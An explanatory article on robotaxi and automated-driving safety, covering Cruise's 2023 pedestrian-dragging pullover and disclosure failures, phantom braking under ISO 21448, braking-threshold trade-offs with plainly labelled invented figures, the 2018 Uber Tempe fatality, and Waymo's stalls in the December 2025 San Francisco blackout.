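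A simpler rule of staying put after any contact would have prevented the dragging, but it would be dangerous on a freeway. If a truck drifted over the line and clipped a robotaxi's mirror at 60 mph, with no pedestrians nearby, stopping in the lane would create a serious hazard when the only damage was a broken mirror. In a separate investigation of Cruise's braking and immobilized cars, NHTSA concluded that the risk from an immobilized car depends heavily on where it is.

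In the previous section's invented figures, moving to the freeway shoulder with one sensor lost prevented 1,895 expected crashes per million events. If dragging a trapped person counts as one crash, moving is better as long as the chance that someone is under the car is below about 1 in 530. On the city street, moving prevented only 30, with the harm from blocked traffic included, so the chance would have to be below about 1 in 33,000. Dragging a person is worse than an average crash, so both thresholds should be lower.

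After a robotaxi has hit an unidentified object just past a crosswalk, seconds after losing track of a pedestrian, any sensible estimate of the chance is far above 1 in 33,000. But the ADS has to make that estimate, and Cruise's software acted as though the chance were zero on the evidence of one leg. It would be safer to rely on facts that the ADS established before the impact, such as the type of road, whether it had tracked anyone nearby in the last several seconds, and whether the object it hit was plainly a car or truck.

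That suggests a two-part rule. After contact with anything that might be a person, on any side of the car, the car should stay where it is until a human has confirmed where everyone is. After contact with another vehicle on a freeway, it should pause for a remote check, then move to the shoulder if nobody is near. In the invented figures, a 30-second pause would add 50 to the freeway total, far less than the 1,895 gained by moving, although the real risk is probably highest in those first seconds. Motorcycles complicate the rule because the software may register contact with a vehicle when the rider is lying on the road.

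This rule would also block more city lanes, because a robotaxi would have to stay in place until somebody answered, even if a bicycle handlebar had only brushed its door. Koopman accepts that drawback, and he suspects that public anger at stranded robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to make its cars move so quickly. Its effect on this particular software is conjecture, but Cruise was certainly under pressure. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had persuaded Cruise in August 2023 to halve its fleet after a run of blocked streets and a collision with a fire truck.

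### The disclosure and the end of the service

The pullover led directly to the woman's further injuries and to the recall. It was also part of a federal investigation, opened by NHTSA on October 16, into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three with injuries, and notes that the car had tried to avoid the collision in all five. The agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

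Cruise's handling of the news caused separate problems. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. The company planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, including those with NHTSA and the DMV, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, and it left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

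The DMV maintains that Cruise did not disclose the second movement and that the department learned of it from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the whole video and that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. But the firm interviewed no regulators and could not determine which video the DMV had seen. Cruise accepted the firm's findings.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Quinn Emanuel calls the order a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman also thinks the communication failure did more than the collision to shut Cruise down. But at the time, Jeff Bleich, then Cruise's chief legal officer, told colleagues that the DMV's main concern was that the car had not distinguished a person from any other object beneath it. He ranked Cruise's silence about the second movement below that. The DMV found out about the maneuver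 and Cruise's silence at roughly the same time, so the order of events does not show which mattered more.

Other consequences are easier to trace to a cause. The California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for incomplete and misleading statements, and Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service about a year after the suspension. Given that delay, neither the 20-foot drag nor the briefings is likely to fully explain General Motors' decision.

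## Unnecessary braking as a safety hazard

Unnecessary hard braking usually puts the driver behind at the greatest risk. Most cars that brake this way probably have working sensors and brakes, but their software has misread the road. The same was true of the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian.

### Harm without a broken part

Carmakers work with two main safety standards. The older one, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a short circuit or a coding error, and is based on the assumption that the car would be safe if every part worked as its designers specified. The newer one, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is for cases where that assumption is wrong. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, attributes the hazards covered by ISO 21448 to the intended function itself rather than to malfunctions.

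ISO 21448 centers on functional insufficiencies, which come in two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the engineers' requirements, such as a rare road sign they left out. A performance insufficiency is a limit of the technology, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either can go unnoticed for years until the car meets a triggering condition, which is a circumstance that makes the system misbehave.

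ISO acknowledges that an insufficiency could also be considered a design fault. The practical difference is how engineers find it. A self-check can detect a dead camera, but it can't detect that a working camera's software has mistaken a sign for a truck. Engineers therefore have to look for the circumstances that cause such errors, and ISO sorts driving scenarios into four areas for this purpose. The examples in the table are illustrative.

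| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A roadside sign that the software classifies correctly | An overhead sign beyond a crest that has already caused needless braking in tests |
| Unknown | An odd scene that nobody has thought of but the car would handle | A life-size picture of a car on the back of a truck, which nobody has tested |

Test driving turns unknown scenarios into known ones, and redesign makes hazardous scenarios non-hazardous. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the hardest to deal with because nobody can list them. Engineers can only estimate how often a car will encounter one, largely by driving long distances and counting the hazardous scenarios they hadn't anticipated.

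ISO's SOTIF standard has some legal weight. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, note that UN Regulation 157 requires safety assessors to be competent in it and that German rules accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art assessment. In July 2026, a US regulator also used the term "functional insufficiency" when discussing robotaxis and emergency crews. But Putze and colleagues criticize the standard for never defining "hazardous behavior", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on that term. The standard also defines "harm" as injury to people, excluding damage to property, so a needless stop that only damages the bumper of the car behind causes no harm in ISO's sense.

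### From a road sign to a rear-end crash

In one of the examples from ISO (2022), a car's automatic emergency braking takes a highway sign for a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes. **The speeds and distances below are invented.**

A robotaxi traveling at 30 meters per second (67 mph) comes over a crest, and an overhead sign appears straight ahead (the triggering condition). The software classifies the sign as a stopped truck (the performance insufficiency). The car brakes at 6 meters per second squared for 1.5 seconds, slowing to 21 meters per second, until the viewing angle changes and the software no longer detects a truck.

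On an empty road, the braking would have no further effect, but a van is 24 meters behind the robotaxi. The van's driver is checking a mirror and takes three seconds to react. He brakes as hard as the robotaxi did, but by then he has less than 4 meters left, and he hits it half a second later at a closing speed of 6 meters per second (about 13 mph). If he had reacted in 1.5 seconds, he would have stopped with 10 meters to spare.

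If both vehicles brake equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by the speed the front car loses multiplied by the following driver's reaction time. If the follower brakes less hard, the gap shrinks by a further ½ × *v*² × (1/*b* − 1/*a*), where *v* is the speed lost, *a* is the front car's deceleration and *b* is the follower's.

| Vehicle behind (invented numbers) | Gap used up if the robotaxi slows by 9 m/s | Gap used up if it stops completely |
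|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Car, driver reacts in 1.5 seconds | 13.5 m | 45 m |
| Car, driver reacts in 3 seconds | 27 m | 90 m |
| Truck, driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, brakes at 4 m/s² | 17 m | 83 m |

A two-second gap at this speed is 60 meters. At that distance, all these drivers can cope with the brief slowdown, but only the alert car driver can cope with the full stop. The risk of a collision therefore depends heavily on whether the car releases its brakes as soon as the phantom disappears. Under the ISO standard on minimal risk maneuvers, a car that starts one by mistake must continue to a standstill, although it may brake more gently than in this example.

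A deliberate stop can also count as what ISO calls an insufficiency of specification. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) applies the standard to a remotely driven car that brakes when it loses its connection. A vehicle close behind is foreseeable, so the fallback is insufficiently specified if it cannot deal with that situation safely.

### When braking is worth the risk

The trade-off between needless stops and missed dangers sets a threshold for braking. With L_false for the harm of a needless brake and L_miss for the harm of a missed hazard, the car should brake when the probability *p* that the hazard is real satisfies

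*p* > L_false / (L_false + L_miss).

Strictly, L_miss is the harm that braking would prevent. If the car is already too close to stop in time, braking prevents less harm, so L_miss falls and the threshold rises.

L_false depends mostly on the vehicle behind. In this table L_miss is 1,000 throughout, and **all the harms are invented**.

| Behind the car | L_false | Brake if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
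| Nobody | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| A car two seconds back | 1 | 0.1% |
| A truck close behind | 50 | 4.8% |

Robotaxis have rear-facing sensors, so an ADS could adjust its threshold for hard braking to the traffic behind it. If there were a 2 percent chance that a shape in the road was a child, the car would then brake hard on an empty street but not with a truck tailgating it. The child would be at greater risk because of how the truck driver was driving, and a designer could reasonably reject such a rule for that reason. Often the car can avoid the choice by braking gently while its sensors collect more data.

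Liability probably encourages companies to design vehicles that brake too readily. The following driver usually gets the blame for a rear-end crash, so the company pays for little of the damage, whereas it would pay heavily if its vehicle hit a pedestrian. A company that counted only its own losses would set L_false too low.

### Why most alarms are false

Because real hazards are rare, most alarms are false even when the detector is good. In an invented example, a fleet's software judges a million doubtful objects, of which 100 are real hazards. The detector catches 99 percent of the real hazards and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of the harmless objects. That produces 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 99 in every 100 alarms are false.

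After an alarm, the probability *p* that braking is needed is about 1 percent. If a car is following two seconds behind, that is ten times the threshold for braking, so braking is the better choice even though it will almost always turn out to be unnecessary. If a truck is close behind, 1 percent is well below the 4.8 percent threshold, and the car should check again before it brakes hard.

If the second look were as accurate as the first and independent of it, about half of the alarms that passed both would be real. But successive images of the same sign are not independent, because whatever fooled the software once will probably fool it again. Waiting also delays braking, and a car moving at 30 meters per second travels 15 meters in half a second. Uber had built a delay into its braking to deal with false alarms before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

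*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) gives an idea of how many collisions a system can miss by waiting to confirm a danger before braking. The researchers simulated a backup brake that relies partly on several consecutive scans for confirmation. In trials where something crossed the car's path, the brake acted needlessly in 799 of 71,497 cases (1.12 percent), but it missed 24.2 percent of the 34,663 collisions it could have avoided. The researchers accept this because the brake is a last resort, and they expect the main system to handle anything that stays visible for longer.

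In those trials, 97 percent of the backup brake's alarms were correct, mainly because about a third of the cases were avoidable collisions. If the same error rates held where only 1 object in 10,000 was dangerous, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct. The real figure might be better, because ordinary traffic is easier to judge than the simulated crossings. Still, a high share of correct alarms in simulation is a poor guide to how often a car will brake unnecessarily on the road. In tests with a braking vehicle ahead, the same brake missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. It also acted in four of the 18 cases that needed no braking, but 18 cases are too few to show much about false alarms.

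*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulates attackers planting false obstacles in a car's lidar data. ISO 21448 excludes attacks, but a car reacts to a planted obstacle much as it does to one it detects by mistake. On highways, the false obstacles caused emergency braking in 41.8 percent of runs. In 72.6 percent of those cases, the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so a very short delay before braking might have prevented most of them. In 38.7 percent of affected runs, the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds right after the braking.

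The same simulation included a subtler error, in which the car underestimated its distance from real obstacles. This made the car keep larger minimum distances, but it also made 46.2 percent more emergency stops and drove 8.1 percent slower in stop-and-go traffic. A designer who looked only at the distances would have concluded that the error made the car safer.

### How much needless braking is acceptable

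Unintended braking is a hazard under ISO 21448 because the driver behind cannot generally prevent the resulting crash, and the crash is not generally harmless. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) work through ISO's example, in which an emergency braking system must not brake unintentionally more often than human drivers cause rear-end crashes.

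The limit on false braking can be estimated from US crash data. NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes in 2019, when Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles. This is one crash every 1.5 million miles, so the system may have at most one false braking event in that distance. To show with 95 percent confidence that it meets this limit, testers must drive about three times as far (−ln(0.05) ≈ 3), or roughly 4.5 million miles, without a single false braking event.

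The limit is strict, since most needless braking hurts nobody. ISO therefore also allows a calculation that breaks the path to harm into steps:

accepted rate of harm = rate of needless braking × P(someone is exposed) × P(they cannot avoid the crash) × P(the crash is severe enough to count)

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a vehicle is close behind in one case out of five, that its driver fails to avoid a crash one time in ten, and that every crash counts toward the limit. The car may then brake needlessly 50 times as often as under the strict limit, or once every 30,000 miles, and the test shortens to about 90,000 miles. For a fleet that drives 6 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2026, the strict limit allows four needless brakings a week and the looser one allows 200.

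The result depends heavily on two guesses about other people's driving. Putze and colleagues object that ISO treats such probabilities as known from field data, when they depend on the system under test. For example, a robotaxi in dense downtown traffic has somebody close behind it more often than an average car does. Putze and colleagues also object to the first stage of ISO's analysis, which treats severity and controllability as yes-or-no questions and leaves out exposure, and so barely distinguishes a false stop at 15 mph from one at 70 mph.

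Betschinske and colleagues had a practical reason to look for shorter tests because the supplier Continental funded their work. They still concluded that no alternative they examined could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Investigations and recalls

In February 2022, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, of about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It had received 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking with driver assistance on. Three years later, the evaluation had not led to a recall. Tesla's driver assistance is a Level 2 system, so a driver can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, but a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to do that.

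Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars in late 2021 after a software update caused false collision warnings and emergency braking. It traced the problem to a communication error between two onboard chips. This counts as a fault under ISO 26262, although a driver behind could not have distinguished the braking from that of a system working as designed.

NHTSA also investigated Cruise after complaints of inappropriate hard braking and several rear-end crashes. According to the California State Assembly, the agency closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise recalled its software. The recall covered nearly 1,200 robotaxis, which had already stopped carrying passengers without a driver.

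NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox in May 2024 after two of the company's test cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists rear-ended them. Both riders had minor injuries. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles in 2025, and NHTSA closed the case. A motorcyclist has no crumple zone and can fall when braking hard, so L_false is higher with a motorcycle behind than with a car at the same distance.

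These cases do not support a ranking of the companies. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which mentions both Tesla's phantom braking and recalls over Zoox's tracking errors, warns that nobody has adjusted such reports for how much the cars drive. In its simulation, missed objects and blind regions raised the odds of harm the most. This result fits the usual assumption that L_miss is larger than L_false, but it does not show how much larger.

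### The federal tests for false activation

In 2024, NHTSA issued a rule that requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles. According to a summary by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the system must brake for a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at speeds up to 45 mph. In track tests at up to 62 mph, the car must avoid touching the target.

The rule also includes two tests for false activation, one in which the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks and one in which it passes between two parked cars. In both tests, the system must not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 meters per second squared) to any braking by the driver.

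These tests cover two known scenarios, which engineers can prepare for. A car that braked unnecessarily every thousand miles could pass if steel plates and parked cars did not trigger the braking. Carmakers' main trade group, which sued over the rule in January 2025, argued that the no-contact requirement would make cars brake earlier than the drivers behind them expect. It said this could cause rear-end crashes, which the rule is meant to prevent.

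The rule gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply, so no new car has to pass either test yet.

### Who causes a rear-end crash

The California State Assembly cites research that found 58 percent of automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Rear-end collisions make up about a third of all police-reported crashes in the United States. This difference is weaker evidence against automated vehicles than it seems.

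Comparing the share of rear-end collisions in automated and human driving can mislead, partly because companies report minor bumps that human drivers would often settle without the police. The share can also rise because other crashes have become rarer. In an invented example, human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, of which 33 are rear-end collisions. An ADS that drives the same distance also has 33 rear-end collisions, but only 24 other crashes instead of 67. Rear-end collisions then make up 58 percent of its 57 crashes, although it has had no more of them than the human drivers.

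The struck car does not always cause a rear-end crash. It may have been waiting at a red light, or braking for a real pedestrian, when a distracted driver ran into it. In other crashes, an ADS brakes for no reason while the driver behind is following too closely, and the police blame that driver in their report. That may be legally correct, but the crash would not have happened without the needless braking.

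Better evidence would compare how often automated and human-driven cars are hit from behind per mile on the same roads. It would also record how hard the struck car braked before each crash and whether it needed to. The figures from 2018 to 2022 come from older software, much of it running in test cars with a human at the wheel, so they are weak evidence about the fleets of 2026.

### California's reports on hard braking

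California now collects some of the missing data under *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules its DMV finalized in April 2026. A braking event is reportable if the ADS cuts the car's speed by at least 3 meters per second (6.7 mph) while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. The car must also be in autonomous mode on a public road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The robotaxi's braking for the overhead sign would qualify.

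The definition covers hard braking whether or not it was necessary, so a car that correctly made an emergency stop for a child would also count. The company must report the time and place, the speed lost, the peak braking, the distance to the object, the closing speed, and the type of object the ADS perceived. One permitted answer is "no recognized object", but that category would not capture every case of phantom braking. If the software mistook a sign for a truck, the object would be recorded as "another vehicle" and the stop would look sensible in the report.

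Companies with a testing permit must report braking events monthly, whether or not a human driver is on board. They must file a report even if they had no events. The requirement begins 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if the count starts on the day the DMV finalized them. A company that applies to test without a driver must also submit its braking events from the previous year on the same or comparable roads.

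California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as operation outside a testing program. Waymo's commercial rides, which make up most of the state's robotaxi traffic, therefore produce no routine braking reports. The 35 mph minimum also excludes many downtown streets.

The California DMV originally proposed that applicants explain what caused each braking event and what they had done about it. It dropped this requirement because reviewing events by hand would take too much labor, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, but it can still request details of a particular incident. The routine reports also have no field for the vehicle behind, so the DMV will learn how hard a test car braked but not whether another vehicle was close enough behind to hit it.

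## Suppressed braking in the 2018 Uber fatality in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with an automated test car. To prevent false alarms, the automated driving system (ADS) held back its brakes for one second after it registered an imminent collision. The best evidence on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame. The report treats the one-second delay as less important than several earlier failures, though people often blame the delay for Herzberg's death.

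### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own ADS. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The car was in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was walking across from the median on the car's left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
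| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; the ADS classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the ADS predicts will stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | New label: vehicle, predicted to stay still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Still a vehicle, now predicted to drive along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The label switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
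| 2.6 | 44.6 | New label: bicycle, predicted to stay still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Still a bicycle, now predicted to ride along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | New label: unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the ADS plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | New label: bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the ADS plans a gradual slowdown |
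| 0.02 | 39.0 | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had begun slowing earlier only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

The ADS predicted an object's path from its label and its previous positions. The label supplied a likely goal, so the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane would continue along that lane. The previous positions could have corrected this prediction by showing Herzberg moving steadily sideways toward the car's lane, but the software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. An unknown object had no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

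The ADS never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even a correct label might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross, because the software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber had reason to expect people to cross midblock, since its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and it trained their operators to watch for such crossings.

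The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. In ISO 21448's terms, the missing jaywalkers were an insufficiency of specification.

### Action suppression

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, the ADS could brake at up to 7 meters per second squared and increase its braking by up to 5 meters per second squared each second (its jerk limit). If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed its planned braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over.

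Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme maneuvers. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the suppression began. IEEE Spectrum's article *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* places the alert at the start of the one-second suppression period, but according to the NTSB, it sounded at the end, 0.2 seconds before impact.

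If the hazard remained after one second, the ADS checked whether it could still avoid the collision within its limits. If so, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and this rule applied in the collision with Herzberg.

The rule amounted to setting the benefit of braking in the previous section's threshold to zero whenever a collision was certain. This was a mistake because a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slow impact than a fast one.

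### The disabled Volvo system

The XC90 came with Volvo's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo attributed this to conflicts between the two systems rather than to false alarms or passenger comfort. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to decide between conflicting commands.

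Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system's pedestrian function was also rated only up to 43 mph, roughly the Uber car's speed before the crash. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. The XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. Volvo's system would therefore probably have saved Herzberg or at least reduced her injuries.

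### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and attributed it to her personal phone, which had distracted her throughout the trip. She was looking down toward the center console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and last looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time.

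The National Transportation Safety Board listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate defense against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed those of Vasquez, the operator in the crash. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) stresses that Uber already had a means of oversight but seldom used it.

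Herzberg also contributed to the crash by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, as did Arizona's transportation department through weak oversight. The state did not require companies to apply if they tested with an operator on board, so Uber had not applied. The median also had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, despite signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

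The NTSB covered action suppression and the disabled Volvo system in separate findings, not in its statement of probable cause. The findings also covered the failure to plan for midblock crossings. The NTSB accepted that a short pause before braking "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It objected to combining the pause with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable, and to removing Volvo's system without fully replacing its capabilities.

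In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green objects that the NTSB named the operator, Vasquez, as the probable cause after explaining why any operator's vigilance would fade over dozens of uneventful trips. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Green's criticism is persuasive for ordinary lapses of attention, which Uber should have expected and guarded against, but weaker for streaming a television show, which company policy prohibited and an operator could choose not to do. Even so, a test program that relied mainly on one unmonitored person in an emergency would probably have failed eventually with a different operator.

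### Uber's changes and the criminal case

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had removed action suppression, allowed the ADS to brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 meters per second cubed. The software now kept an object's history when the object's label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross midblock. Uber had also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking could stay on. Each car again carried two people, and a camera alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

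*What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) notes that prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offense was an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

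Accounts differed on what Vasquez was looking at. Her lawyers said she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) adds that Vasquez claimed Uber had told her to monitor the messages continuously, while Uber said she was supposed to do so only when she was not driving. She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators log unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time.

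### Did suppressing false alarms kill her?

This explanation dates from the NTSB's preliminary findings in May 2018. As METRO Magazine reported, the ADS determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed emergency braking, but Uber did not enable emergency braking under computer control, to prevent "erratic vehicle behavior". *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) still states that the car did not brake because Uber had disabled the ADS's emergency braking. The final report describes a more complicated design, in which the ADS could brake fairly hard, but only within its limits and only if that would prevent the crash.

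The simulations and logged speeds allow a rough test of which changes would have been enough. When suppression began, the car was traveling at 19.3 meters per second, about 22 meters from the point of impact. Stopping at the maximum permitted deceleration of 7 meters per second squared takes 19.3² / (2 × 7), or about 27 meters, even if the brakes reach full force instantly. Under Uber's jerk limit, the brakes needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach full force, and the impact was 1.2 seconds away. The last three rows of the table are estimates based on these figures.

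| What if only this had been different? | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Vasquez had been watching the road | No crash, or a slower one |
| Volvo's system had stayed on | No crash in 17 of 20 simulations; under 10 mph in the others |
| The ADS had run Uber's software of September 2018 | No crash, in Uber's own simulation |
| The ADS had skipped the one-second pause | Almost the same crash, with an earlier alert |
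| It had skipped the pause and braked up to its old limits | Impact at about 30 to 35 mph |
| It had done so with the new jerk limit | Impact at about 23 mph |

Removing only the pause would have made very little difference. The software would still have calculated that it could not prevent the crash, sounded the alert, and slowed the car gradually, just a second earlier. Vasquez might have looked up slightly sooner, but too late to stop. Removing all the restrictions on hard braking might have saved Herzberg's life, though the car would still have hit her.

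Any of the first three changes alone would probably have been enough. A second crew member might also have spotted her, but nobody has tested that, and the second person's job had mainly been to take notes on a laptop. Stricter state oversight could have worked only by making Uber change its crews or software before the crash.

The third row of the table points to the most important technical failure. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its later software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking with more than four seconds left. That version included many changes, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping an object's history. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) interprets the crash as a failure to balance accuracy against speed, because the ADS did not reach a stable classification of what was ahead for several seconds. But a record of Herzberg's movement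 across the road would have been enough reason to slow down, whether the software classified her as a cyclist or a pedestrian.

Slowing down at that stage would also have been comfortable. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 meters away and could have stopped by braking at 2.7 meters per second squared, roughly half the level that California now counts as a reportable braking event. *Vision Zero* (2019) argues more generally that gentle, early braking does little harm when the alarm is false, so designers can set a system to respond to weaker evidence and miss fewer real dangers. Smooth driving conflicted with Herzberg's safety only after the ADS had let more than four seconds pass without braking.

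The popular explanation could, in one respect, be more accurate than the braking figures suggest. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) relayed a report, based on two anonymous Uber sources, that the company had tuned its braking to respond less to unidentified objects. The NTSB confirmed that the ADS ignored unknown objects unless they were directly in its path, but it did not say why Uber designed it that way. If Uber did so to reduce needless braking, its effort to prevent false alarms contributed to the crash well before action suppression began.

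The benefits of action suppression are just as hard to measure. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. That gave Uber some reason to worry about sudden stops, but the NTSB does not report how many of those crashes followed needless braking, or how many false alarms action suppression had prevented. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression, but it had changed much else in the software at the same time and was testing at no more than 25 mph.

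## Why robotaxis stall in traffic and the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

The Uber car in Tempe kept going when its software could not consistently classify what was ahead. Stopping to ask for remote assistance avoids that mistake, but it works only if somebody answers promptly. During a power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars sent more requests than its staff could handle, and many cars waited for a reply at intersections where the traffic lights were out.

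### Routes to a stall

Much of the public information about these requests comes from letters that seven companies sent to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in early 2026. One of them, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), gives an unusual road closure as a reason for a driverless truck to ask for help. Motional's letter describes a robotaxi that encounters odd traffic controls at a pickup area. The car stops and proposes a plan, which a remote assistant can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes around the blockage. Unfamiliar scenes become rarer as software improves. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of Motional's remote sessions in 2022 but about 6 percent by 2026.

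A car that sends a confirmation request already has a plan, usually a good one, and stops to have it checked. Waymo wrote in its letter that its ADS may ask for more context even when it "can confidently proceed". The company chooses the confidence threshold for proceeding without confirmation, so it can prevent these stalls by lowering the threshold, at some risk.

A lost connection can also stop a car, though most of the companies told Markey that their vehicles would then pull over or stop safely by themselves. Cars also stop because of faults, or because a passenger has left a door open and the car cannot close ordinary hinged doors by itself.

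Finally, one robotaxi can block another. Sam Gebler, the president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, described lines of cars in which the first one cannot determine what to do and "the rest turn into paperweights", according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Smith, who has seen such jams, points out that clearing one may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

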